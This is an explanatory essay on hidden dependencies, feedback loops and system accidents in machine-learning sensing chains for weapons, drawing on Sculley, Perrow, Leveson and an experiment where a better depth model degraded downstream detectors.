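# Entanglement and hidden feedback loops in machine-learning pipelines for weapon sensing

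## Sensing chains, hidden technical debt and system accidents

A weapon's sensing chain is the sequence of sensors and software that turns raw signals into an identified, tracked object the weapon can engage. Radars and cameras supply the signals. Software then finds objects in them, follows the objects over time, sorts them into types and merges the result with reports from other sensors. Finally, a person or a program decides whether to fire. Engineers can write the rules for a stage by hand or fit its behaviour to recorded data. A stage fitted to data is called a learned component.

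Stages that depend on one another can go wrong together, and researchers in software engineering and sociology have described how. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), the Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues described how learned components come to depend on each other without anybody having planned it. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal accidents* (1999), first published in 1984 after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some systems produce accidents through interactions among their parts that nobody foresaw. The engineers may have rediscovered Perrow's problem, though the two literatures use some of the same words for different things.

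### One contact, from echo to firing decision

Suppose an aircraft is 40 kilometres from an air-defence radar and flying straight at it at 250 metres per second (invented figures). It will arrive in 160 seconds, and the whole chain has to finish before then.

The radar sends out pulses and records what comes back, most of which is noise or echoes from rain, sea or hillsides. The detector compares the strength of the return in each small cell of range and bearing with a threshold, and reports a detection wherever the return is stronger. A lower threshold catches fainter aircraft but produces many more false alarms. For each detection, the detector passes on only a time, a range, a bearing, and perhaps a height, a closing speed and a signal strength. It does not pass on returns that fell just under the threshold. With a camera, the detector marks a box in one image and gives it a score.

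A single detection gives no history. The tracker supplies one by keeping a track, a running record of one supposed object. If the radar scans every four seconds, the tracker uses the aircraft's last position and velocity to predict that it should now be one kilometre closer. It searches near that point for a new detection, assigns the detection to the track, and corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

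In this simple case, K lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the measurement deserves more trust than the prediction. The tracker passes on a track number, a position and a velocity, with an estimate of their uncertainty. If it assigns the wrong detection to a track, it combines data from two objects into one history, which later stages receive in the same form as any other.

Next the classifier assigns the track a type, such as aircraft or missile. It may use speed, height, echo strength, an image, or the reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. It passes on a label and usually a score. In some designs the label also goes back to the tracker, which can then use different motion models for missiles and airliners.

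A second radar may be following the same aircraft. Before combining the two tracks, sensor fusion must decide whether they refer to one object, a step called track correlation. A standard rule then weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance (the average squared error). If the sensors' errors are independent and their variances are a and b, the fused variance is ab/(a + b), so two equally good sensors give a result with half the variance of either. Fusion passes on a single track with one track number, one position and one identity. It does not pass on any disagreement between the two sources unless the designers provided for that.

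At the engagement decision, a person, a program or both rank the tracks by threat and choose whether to fire. The order goes to the weapon, but the ranking often feeds back to the sensors too. A high-ranking track gets more of the radar's time and may have a camera pointed at it, so the chain's output partly determines its next input.

The data passed between stages is mostly bare numbers, which Sculley and colleagues list among their warning signs. A bare number carries no record of the model that produced it or of how to use it. A classifier score of 0.9 may mean that nine in ten such tracks turn out to be missiles, or it may only be the largest of several scores that add up to one, and the next stage receives the same number in either case.

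Any of these stages can be learned from data. Learning best suits camera detectors and image classifiers, because nobody knows how to write rules for what a truck looks like from above. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in 2017, began by training detectors for drone video. A tracker's motion model, the weights in a fusion stage and a threat ranking can also be learned. Makers seldom publish which stages of a fielded chain are learned, so the question has to be asked again after every accident.

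### How learned components come to depend on each other

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992 to describe the problems that building software quickly causes later. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine-learning systems have all the technical debt of ordinary code plus some of their own, and that this extra debt arises between components, so reviewing any one component's code won't reveal it. They explain that engineers use machine learning exactly where they cannot express the desired behaviour in software logic without outside data. A learned component therefore has no complete written specification, which makes it hard to isolate from other components.

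Machine-learning models entangle their input features. If the distribution of values in one feature changes, the importance, weights or use of all the others may change as well, whether engineers retrain the model in one go or let it adapt as it runs. Adding or removing a feature can have the same effect, as can changing a learning setting or the choice of training data. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" calls this the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In a sensing chain, for example, engineers might upgrade a radar so that it measures height more accurately. If the retrained classifier then gives height more weight and speed less, it may give a different label to an object that it used to distinguish by speed alone, even though neither the object's speed nor the measurement of it has changed.

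Entanglement also reaches across models that work side by side. Engineers often combine several models because their errors are uncorrelated, so that one catches what another misses. Sculley and colleagues point out that improving one member can then make the combination worse, if the errors it still makes coincide more often with the errors of the others. A little arithmetic makes this less strange. Two detectors watch the same sky, each misses one aircraft in ten, and the misses are independent, so both miss the same aircraft one time in a hundred. Engineers then improve the first detector until it misses only one in twenty, but every aircraft that it still misses is one the second detector misses too. The pair now misses five in a hundred. One detector has become twice as good and the pair five times as bad. (Researchers have since measured a related effect in a chain for cars, where a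 better depth model made two detectors worse.)

An unannounced correction can do similar damage. In another of the paper's examples, a model is trained on a badly calibrated input signal, which someone upstream later corrects. A comparable case in weapon sensing would be a radar with a constant range error, where a classifier trained on the wrong ranges is unprepared for the corrected ones. Keeping a frozen copy of the old signal until somebody has checked the new one avoids the sudden change, but the model runs on stale data in the meantime.

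A correction cascade forms when a team has a model for problem A, needs one for a slightly different problem A′, and trains a small second model to correct the first one's output. A third model, for problem A″, may then be trained to correct the second. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes this only in symbols, but a field example might be a classifier trained on desert imagery and sent to a northern front, where one model corrects for snow and another for snow at dusk. If the developer then ships a better desert classifier, both corrections still compensate for errors it no longer makes. The paper calls the result an "improvement deadlock", in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse, which discourages developers from improving any of them. The alternatives are to train the original model to distinguish the cases or to build a separate model for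 the new problem.

An undeclared consumer is a system or person that uses a component's output without its maintainers knowing. The paper describes a model that writes its predictions to a file or log, which another team then finds and uses because engineers under deadline pressure take the most convenient signal. For example, a battery's tracker might put out a quality figure for each track so that its maintainers can monitor the radar's health. A neighbouring headquarters might read the figure off the data link and use it to remove poor tracks from the commander's display. If the maintainers rescale the figure months later, all their own tests could pass while aircraft disappear from a display they don't know exists. The paper suggests access controls and written agreements about who may use what. It also warns that undeclared consumers can create hidden feedback loops.

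Feedback loops come in two forms. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. For example, if a detector decides which video clips to save for labelling, the objects it misses never reach the archive used for its next training. Engineers can weaken the loop by selecting some data at random or by isolating some data from the model's influence.

Loops of this kind predate modern machine learning. In the master's thesis *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams (2021) describes "bursting", a fault in the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s. These controllers use the behaviour of the plant they run to estimate its properties. While a controller holds the plant steady, the signals contain too little information to fix those estimates, so the estimates drift until the plant suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillation supplies the missing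 information, the estimates recover and the plant settles. Williams writes that designers could not predict bursting because it happens only when the controller is running the real plant.

A hidden feedback loop runs unnoticed through another system or the outside world. In the paper's first example, one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them. Improving one changes what users click, and the clicks change how the other behaves. In the second example, two investment companies each run a model that predicts the stock market, and a bug in one alters its bidding, which moves the prices the other learns from. Two air-defence batteries covering the same corridor could form such a loop with no connection except the pilots flying through it. Suppose new software makes the first battery's radar lock onto aircraft earlier. Pilots hear their warning receivers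 and turn or dive. The second battery's classifier counts abrupt manoeuvres as a sign of hostility, so it rates more friendly aircraft as hostile. Its own radar then locks onto them, and the pilots manoeuvre again in view of the first battery.

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" is an essay from experience and reports no measurements of its own. The one disaster it mentions is the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of 465 million dollars in 45 minutes, apparently because nobody had removed obsolete experimental code. The paper's account of that loss doesn't involve a learned model. Hidden dependencies in weapon sensing can also arise without one, since a hand-written tracker can have undeclared consumers as easily as a neural network can, and a feedback loop can run through rules. Machine learning makes such dependencies more common and harder to find.

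In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) review 60 primary studies and propose a new classification of 31 types of debt, grouped by root cause into seven classes, from data and libraries to testing. The 2015 paper was mainly about maintenance costs, whereas the review treats undeclared consumers and feedback loops as systemic risks and links the 31 types to six safety hazards and twelve security vulnerabilities. They fault Sculley and colleagues for offering no mitigation strategies. That seems harsh, given the remedies above, and the review's own comparison of earlier work credits Sculley and colleagues with conceptual suggestions.

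*From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026), by the same group, extends the 31 types to AI agents that plan, use tools and work with other agents. Older debts such as hidden feedback loops reappear as cascading failures and unsafe autonomous decisions. The group derived this mapping from theory, so it is best read as a list of things to look for. They also write that earlier work assumed static pipelines with fairly isolated components. A sensing chain is a pipeline, but Sculley and colleagues wrote their paper largely to argue that the components of a learned pipeline are not isolated.

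### What Perrow meant

Perrow's theory grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, which Scharre (2016) retells from Perrow's book in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag for other equipment covered the light that would have shown it. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened as it should and then stuck open, and its indicator also failed. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, there were four failures, three of which had happened before, and the operators would easily have handled any one of them alone.

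Perrow drew two properties from such cases. The first, interactive complexity, is the tendency of a system's parts to interact in ways that nobody planned and that people cannot see or cannot understand at the time. He insists that it is a property of the whole system, not of any single part or operator. Most interactions in any system are what he calls linear, which means they follow the expected sequence or are at least easy to see. For example, a crane operator knows what will happen if the load drops on the boiler. Complex interactions are unintended, or were once intended but have since been forgotten. They are few even in the most complex systems, so linear and complex systems differ only in degree.

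One of his examples is a tanker that grazed a submerged wreck on the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where the tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then along a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The tank and the engine had no shared function and were linked only by their position.

Physical closeness is one source of such links, and Perrow names feedback loops among the others. Some loops are deliberate, as when a chemical plant uses waste heat from one step to warm an earlier one. Perrow is concerned with interactions that no one designed or intended. Indirect information is another source. People who cannot observe a process infer its state from instruments, and according to *Accidents, Normal*, the indications at Three Mile Island were correct but misleading. Almost all information in a sensing chain is indirect. The operator sees a symbol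 with a number and a label, several stages removed from the echo.

Feedback makes the sensing chain less linear than it looks on paper. Detection comes before tracking and tracking before classification, but labels also go back to the tracker and rankings go back to the radar. Other loops may run outside the chain.

Perrow's other property is tight coupling, which means a system has little slack. Processing cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and designers must build in any buffers or substitutes beforehand. A loosely coupled system gives people time to improvise, as when a university finds a replacement for an absent teacher. The approaching aircraft's 160 seconds are enough time for a second look or a radio call, but hardly for both, and a faster or closer object leaves less. How tightly a sensing chain is coupled therefore depends on the object's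 speed and distance as well as the chain's design. A crew that has to approve each shot adds slack if it has the time and information to refuse.

The term "coupling" can mislead here because Sculley and colleagues use it differently from Perrow. They write that an undeclared consumer creates a "hidden tight coupling", meaning that maintainers cannot change one component without disturbing another. That problem develops over months, as software is updated, whereas Perrow's coupling concerns seconds or minutes during operation. A sensing chain can have a lot of the first kind and never hurt anyone, because nothing urgent depends on the disturbed output. The danger arises when an update introduces a hidden dependency and an engagement months later leaves no time to discover it.

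A system accident results from the unanticipated interaction of several failures. Perrow considers such accidents inevitable over time in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. He calls them "normal" for that reason, though he grants that they are rare.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Perrow's definition requires at least two failures. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) add in a footnote to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that accidents can also happen when components that are all working interact unsafely. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made this idea central to her work on safety. The trade magazine *Control* quotes her as saying that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", and she attributes these accidents to the system's design and the interaction of its components.

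In a hypothetical sensing chain, a radar reports positions to within 100 metres and a camera swings to a reported position within two seconds, as their specifications require. In those two seconds the target flies 500 metres, which takes it out of the camera's 300-metre-wide view, and another aircraft happens to be there instead. The classifier correctly identifies the aircraft in the picture, but the chain attaches that identity to the first aircraft's track, even though the radar, camera and classifier would each pass a test against their own specifications.

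One could argue that this is still a system accident in Perrow's sense, because he counts design and procedures among the things that can fail, along with equipment, operators, supplies and the environment. On that view, the designer's forgetting the two seconds of flight made the design faulty, which is a failure. Peter Ladkin, writing on computer-related failures and digital avionics, goes further and argues that whether a failure counts as one of a component or of an interaction depends on how the analyst divides the system into subsystems. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* observes that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part, so whether any part failed here depends on whether the analyst counts the handover from radar to camera as one.

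The dispute is partly about how to classify accidents, but it also affects what investigators examine. An investigator who looks for broken parts will test the radar and the camera, find that both work, and be inclined to blame the crew, while one who accepts that working parts can combine badly will examine the interface. It is therefore useful to reserve "system accident" for Perrow's interaction of several failures and "component-interaction accident" for the case Leveson describes, where every part meets its specification.

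Learned components make the second kind of case more likely, since their specifications are usually statistical. A detector required to find 95 per cent of the aircraft in a test set can miss one in twenty and still meet its specification, so nobody can call a single miss in use a component failure. If the scene was unlike anything in the test set, the specification does not cover it, and the question of whether the detector complied has no answer.

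Dulac and colleagues also reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable. They argue that he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and that although he is right that it adds complexity, designers can also remove hazards, simplify, and decouple. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart. Designers also don't need to predict every cause of an accident to protect against it, since a ship can carry lifeboats without a list of all the ways it might sink. This is a good argument against fatalism, but their claim that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity is less convincing, because Perrow classifies dams as tightly coupled and quite linear.

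### Perrow's theory in weapons and AI

Scharre made the most direct application to weapons. He measures danger by damage potential, the harm an autonomous system could do before a human operator can correct it. This depends on the hazard of the task and the time between failure and correction. A weapon that stops for approval before each engagement keeps that time short. A fully autonomous one might keep engaging the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and other copies with the same flaw might do so simultaneously. His military evidence comes from the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Williams argues more narrowly that autonomous weapons make normal accidents more dangerous by raising the potential harm, without adding new kinds of failure. That is hard to reconcile with the thesis's own account of bursting, in which adaptive controllers introduced a fault that simpler ones had never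 shown.

Matthijs Maas argued in a 2018 conference paper that regulation of AI in general should take "normal AI accidents" into account. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) build on his work in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* and place AI on Perrow's chart. They judged the systems of their day complex but only loosely coupled, since few products fed one model's output into another, and they expected the coupling to tighten. A sensing chain with several learned stages already connects models in this way. More usefully, they observe that older translation software worked in separate steps, each with a sanity check that could stop an error from spreading, whereas a single network trained from end to end has no such checkpoints. Merging a detector, a tracker and a classifier into one model would remove some interfaces where things go wrong, but it would also remove the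 places where people could notice errors.

Some of this work stretches Perrow's term "normal accident". Scharre applies it to the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and to the Fukushima meltdown, and Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined. *Accidents, Normal* uses a stricter definition and finds that Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not truly system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), an article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, also rejects the idea that disasters such as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima, Bhopal and Challenger were freak accidents arising from inherently unforeseeable interactions, and for that reason recommends that people who evaluate AI study them. The stricter reading of Perrow supports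 this view of Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger. Jeffrey Ding raises a related objection about military software, which belongs with the discussion of the Patriot record. Applying the label to any complicated disaster makes it useless as an explanation and excuses people who had fair warning.

### Three questions for every case

Investigators don't always record the details needed to tell whether an accident was Perrow's kind, Leveson's kind or an ordinary breakdown. An analyst can ask the same three questions about each case once it is clear whether any learned component was involved.

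The classification of an accident depends on whether each component met its own specification. If exactly one did not, and its failure explains the outcome, the accident was a component failure, however severe. If two or more failures combined, it may have been a system accident. If every component met its specification, the accident is the kind Leveson describes. For the reason Ladkin gives, investigators have to name the components and say where the specification came from. For a learned component, they also have to say whether the specification covered the conditions on the day of the accident.

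The more specific the existing warning about an interaction, the weaker the claim that the resulting accident was a system accident in Perrow's sense. Since 2015, any engineer could have read in "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" that undeclared consumers exist, but not that a particular headquarters uses a particular number. An earlier exercise report describing the same fault would be a much more specific warning, even if it never reached the crew.

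A cross-check compares one source or stage of the chain with another to catch errors. It can miss an error because both sources share the same mistake. It can also find a disagreement that nobody sees, because fusion may average the two reports into one, a later stage may accept only a single label, or the warning may appear on an unwatched screen or a light covered by a repair tag. More sensors might help with the first problem if their errors are independent. They don't help with the second unless the disagreement is passed down the chain to someone who still has time to act on it.

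## A better depth model that made two detectors worse

Sculley and colleagues warned that improving one learned component can harm the components around it, but they offered no measurements. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on a chain of neural networks that a self-driving car might use to find other cars and pedestrians. When they replaced the network that estimates distance with a more accurate one, most of the detectors that depend on it got worse, even after retraining.

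They call this a self-defeating improvement. Suppose model v feeds its output to model w, so that v is upstream and w is downstream. Engineers replace v with v′, which does at least as well on v's own test, and then retrain w on the new outputs to get w′. If ℓ stands for a model's error on its own fixed test, the improvement is self-defeating when

ℓ(v′) ≤ ℓ(v) but ℓ(w′) > ℓ(w)

The downstream model got worse even after retraining, which is surprising because retraining should normally let a model adapt to a changed input.

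### The experiment

The pipeline begins with two cameras side by side. An object's position shifts between the two images, and the shift is larger for nearer objects. This shift, measured in pixels, is called the disparity, and the object's depth (its distance from the cameras) equals a constant divided by the disparity. A neural network estimates the disparity at every pixel, and a fixed formula converts the estimates into a cloud of three-dimensional points, called "pseudo-LiDAR" because it imitates the output of a laser scanner. Detectors then use the points and the images to draw a three-dimensional box around each car or pedestrian. Both the disparity network and the detectors are learned.

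Wu and colleagues trained two published detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, once for cars and once for pedestrians, and tested them on KITTI, a public collection of driving images. The old and new depth networks had the same architecture, but the old one was trained to minimise its average depth error in metres and the new one to minimise its average disparity error in pixels. The test for the depth stage also measured disparity error, which fell from 1.28 to 1.21 with the new network.

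The detectors were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the real objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one enough, either in three dimensions or as seen from above. The pedestrian tests included only people within 20 metres. The last column below shows how the same detector designs did with the true depth.

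| Detector and target | View | Old depth network | New depth network | True depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN, cars | 3D | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Point-RCNN, cars | from above | 50.34 | 49.30 | 78.43 |
| Frustum PointNet, cars | 3D | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Frustum PointNet, cars | from above | 43.79 | 42.77 | 67.35 |
| Point-RCNN, pedestrians | 3D | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Point-RCNN, pedestrians | from above | 38.51 | 31.47 | 63.00 |
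| Frustum PointNet, pedestrians | 3D | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |
| Frustum PointNet, pedestrians | from above | 50.49 | 48.29 | 65.92 |

Point-RCNN lost almost seven points on pedestrians, about a fifth of its score. Frustum PointNet lost two points on pedestrians when measured from above and none when measured in three dimensions. It may have suffered less because it detects the person in the ordinary image before using the point cloud, though nobody tested that explanation.

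The losses on cars are only about one point each. The paper gives one figure per combination, with no spread over repeated training runs, so chance may account for part of these losses. In *End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR for Image-Based 3D Object Detection*, Qian, Garg and colleagues (2020) trained single parts of a similar chain for longer, and the three-dimensional score moved by up to 0.4 points on moderately difficult cars and up to 1.4 on easy ones. All four car figures in the table fell, but they aren't independent, because they all come from one pair of depth networks. The pedestrian loss with Point-RCNN is much harder to attribute to chance.

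### How the error divides

To explain such results, Wu and colleagues take the downstream model's error beyond that of the best possible model for the task, and divide it into three terms:

excess error = upstream error + downstream approximation error + downstream estimation error

An update can reduce the upstream model's error on its own test and still increase any of these terms.

Upstream error is the error that would remain even with an ideal detector, because the depth network has already lost information the detector needs. It rises when a new depth network becomes less accurate on the details that affect detection, while becoming more accurate elsewhere. In the paper's example, an image model that separates cats from dogs might improve by representing all dogs in the same way, but a later model could not use that representation to tell breeds apart.

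Downstream approximation error is the gap between that ideal detector and the best detector possible with the design the engineers chose. In one of the paper's illustrations, the upstream model places each example at a point in a plane, and the downstream model can separate the two classes only with a straight line. The improved upstream model moves the points closer to their true positions, but the true boundary is curved, so the line separates the classes less well than before.

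Even when the design allows for a good detector, training on limited data may not find it. The extra error this causes is the downstream estimation error. The paper illustrates it with a downstream model that can fit curves but has only six labelled examples. After the upstream improvement, the correct curve is more complicated, and six examples are no longer enough to determine it.

When two upstream models feed the same downstream model, the upstream error also includes an upstream compatibility error, because the best choice for one model depends on what the other does. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chain has to separate two kinds of missile from two kinds of aircraft, all equally common. The radar test reports "missile" for missile 1 and aircraft 1, and the infrared test reports "missile" for missile 1 and aircraft 2. Each test is wrong half the time, but the two agree on every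 missile and disagree on every aircraft, so a fusion stage that learns this pattern makes no mistakes. Engineers then improve the radar test so that it also recognises missile 2. Missile 2 and aircraft 1 now produce the same pair of results, so the fusion stage cannot tell them apart even after retraining. The radar test's error rate has fallen from 50 to 25 per cent, but the chain's has risen from zero to 25 per cent.

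### Distant cars and noisy pedestrians

The car detectors probably got worse because of upstream error. If depth in metres is 400 divided by disparity in pixels (400 is an invented round figure), an object at 10 metres has a disparity of 40 pixels and one at 50 metres has a disparity of 8. A disparity estimate that is one pixel too low places the nearby object 26 centimetres too far away and the distant one more than seven metres too far. Training on error in metres therefore pushes a network to get distant points right, whereas training on error in pixels treats both mistakes alike.

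The measurements fit this account. Within 20 metres, the new network had a disparity error of 1.21, compared with 1.32 for the old one, but beyond 20 metres its error was higher, at about 1.2 compared with 1.1. (One caption in the paper states the reverse, but the figures and main text agree.) Most cars in the images are fairly far away. At 50 metres, using the same invented constant, a disparity error of a tenth of a pixel changes the estimated depth by about 60 centimetres. The car test required the overlap between the two boxes to be 70 per cent of their combined volume. A perfectly sized box around a four-metre car fails that test once it is off by about 70 centimetres along the car's length.

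For cars, I think it is largely right to object that the new depth network wasn't really "better", as the paper calls it. It did better on disparity, which its training had also rewarded, and the old network might well have won if the test had measured depth in metres. In practice, teams make such mistakes by improving the metric they have agreed to improve.

 The objection doesn't work for pedestrians, because the new network was more accurate at exactly the distances where the pedestrian test took place.

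The pedestrian detectors therefore need another explanation. They were tested only on people within 20 metres but trained on people at every distance. Wu and colleagues infer that the new depth network's noisier points for distant people made it harder for the detectors to learn what a person looks like, so they did worse on nearby people too. This would be a downstream error, either of approximation or of estimation. To check, they trained the detectors only on people within 20 metres. The new depth network then improved both detectors, raising Point-RCNN's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14.

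This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the car explanation, because it comes from changing the training data as well as from sorting errors by distance. However, the repair only brought Point-RCNN to 34.20, slightly below the 34.42 it scored before any changes. With the old depth network, leaving distant pedestrians out of the training data lowered the score by almost four points, so they had been useful examples. The repair also depended on knowing that the new network was more accurate than the old one at short range but less accurate at long range. A detector team that received only the overall figure of 1.21 could not have known this.

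### A correction that outlives its error

Many model chains won't be fully retrained with every update. The correction cascades that Sculley and colleagues described in symbols can then be worked out in numbers.

Suppose a detector reports "missile, 90 per cent" for a group of contacts of which only 70 per cent are missiles. The fusion stage has learned from past data to correct for this. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false:

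- reported: ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20
- correct: ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85
- excess that fusion subtracts: 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35

The chain as a whole correctly gives 70 per cent. The detector's makers then fix the overconfidence, and the new version reports 70 per cent for the same contacts. The fusion stage still subtracts 1.35, giving 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.50, or a probability of about 38 per cent. If the chain discards anything below 50 per cent, it now discards these contacts, even though seven in ten are missiles.

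If fusion subtracts the same amount at every score, the corrected detector has to report more than 79 per cent before the fused figure passes 50. Every contact it rates between 50 and 79 per cent wrongly falls below the threshold. Retraining the fusion stage would solve the problem, so this isn't a self-defeating improvement under the strict definition. But a team that doesn't know the fusion stage contains a correction will see that the new detector made the chain worse and may go back to the old one.

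People can learn such corrections too. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on how people who operate a learned system can perform worse after the system improves. A crew that has learned to discount the detector's 90 per cent is in much the same position as the fusion stage, and a software update won't change that habit.

### Remedies and their costs

Joint training addresses the cause of the car problem by using detection errors to adjust the depth network as well as the detector. Qian and colleagues did this with a similar chain a year before the experiment on self-defeating improvements. They pointed out that only about a tenth of the pixels in the KITTI images belong to cars and people, so a depth network that weighs all pixels equally mostly learns about the background. With Point-RCNN, joint training raised the three-dimensional score from 50.1 to 51.7 on moderately difficult cars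 and from 67.9 to 71.1 on easy ones. A real laser scanner gave 78.9 on the moderately difficult cars, so most of the gap remained.

They had to balance the two signals carefully to keep training stable, and gave the Point-RCNN signal a hundredth of the weight of the depth signal. They also had to keep the original penalty for wrong depths. Without it, they warn, the two networks can settle on an arbitrary representation between them that lowers the training error but does much worse on new images. The penalty also keeps the depth map in a form that a person can inspect.

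Research on self-driving cars has moved toward joint training. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, attributes the move to the misaligned objectives of separately trained modules and to the information that thresholds and filters discard between them. Joint training doesn't make the objectives agree, though. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) addresses the conflict between perception and planning within one network by dividing their training objectives into two groups, and reports better results on a driving benchmark. Many chains can't be trained jointly at all. Wu and colleagues mention models from outside suppliers, incompatible software, and upstream models with hundreds of dependants as obstacles. The first obstacle arises when a buyer gets a radar from one company and a classifier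 from another.

Wu and colleagues propose calibrated outputs as an easier remedy, but did not test them. A calibrated detector is right 70 per cent of the time when it reports 70 per cent confidence. If every version meets that standard, the fusion stage doesn't have to correct the confidence scores, so a new version can't make its corrections wrong. But calibration holds only for conditions like those in the calibration data, so engineers have to check it again for a new climate or a new enemy. Adding calibration to an existing chain is also the same change that caused the trouble in the missile example. It would not have helped the pedestrian detectors, whose problem was noise in the points.

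Besides stale data, frozen versions have the drawback that the chain may have to run several of them at once. Two consumers will also sometimes produce conflicting results for the same contact only because they use different versions.

Another approach is to constrain the update itself. Researchers who study backward-compatible updates count negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) shows how an average can hide them, with a small example of two updates that have the same net change in accuracy, although one has one negative flip in ten cases and the other has three. Published rates are not always comparable, because some papers divide the flips by all cases and others, such as *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), divide them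 only by the cases the old model got right.

According to the overview in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, or by keeping the old model's predictions and choosing between old and new case by case. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) aims to keep correct answers far enough from the model's decision boundary that a slight shift of the boundary doesn't overturn them, which can otherwise happen even to confident answers. Compatibility can require much more computing power. *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatiblility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion* (2023) notes that a compatible model may be several times larger than the plain new one, for instance when it is an ensemble. The extra size is inconvenient in a data centre and could make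 the model impractical on a small drone.

Engineers could avoid a lot of testing if they could predict which cases will flip. The 2026 study of version updates looked for signals that would predict flips in language models across different kinds of task, and found no universal one, so engineers have to run the cases and check. They also have to check the detectors' output, because a depth map has no right or wrong label that could flip. In the experiment with the two depth networks, the damage appeared only in the detectors.

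In end-to-end regression testing, engineers run the whole chain on a fixed set of raw recordings before and after every change and compare the final results contact by contact. The choice of recordings matters. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) describes a financial team whose blacklist relies on a text-recognition model to read certain names. A new version of the model could read better on average but still misread those names, and only a test set that contains them would reveal the problem. *RAGFlip* (2026) applies the same approach to document search, swapping one retrieval model for another and looking for individual queries that get worse.

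The most detailed recent results come from *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), which took a simulated robot arm through six rounds of software upgrades, with 15 random starting points. Each new version had to pass compatibility checks and a sandbox test, then run in shadow, alongside the active version but without control of the robot. Shadow running revealed 40 per cent of the regressions, all of which the sandbox had missed. With these checks, the system activated no unsafe versions, while with immediate upgrades the rate of unsafe activations reached 60 per cent by the last round. Task success was lower with the checks, at 67.4 per cent against 72.9 with immediate upgrades. When behaviour drifted after activation, returning to the old version worked in about 80 per cent of cases, so rollback is not reliable enough to use alone.

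Shadow running would suit a radar that monitors busy airspace every day, but it would be less informative about missiles because there are hardly any to observe in peacetime.

### From cars to weapons

The error decomposition applies to weapon sensing as well as to cars, because it requires only that one learned stage feeds another and that engineers judge each by its own test. The trade between near and far accuracy can also occur in weapon sensing. If a contract rewards a lower average range error, a supplier can achieve it by doing better on the many close contacts and slightly worse on the few distant ones, which may be the ones that matter most for classification.

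These numbers can't be applied directly to weapon sensing, because they come from stereo cameras on a car and nobody has published a comparable measurement for a fielded weapon. The chain also had no tracker, so the experiment can't show whether combining detections over time would hide the losses or make them worse. The theory is limited too, because Wu and colleagues assume that information flows in only one direction. A sensing chain has feedback loops, so changing the depth stage could also change what the sensors look at next.

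Military buyers need to decide when a change to one component should trigger a new test of the whole chain. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for rigorous verification and realistic testing. However, Scharre noted in a commentary for the think tank CNAS (2023) that the measures now have to "provide sufficient confidence", while the older text said "ensure". Before that revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* urged the department to define how its senior review would handle retrained models. President Trump ordered another update to the directive in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

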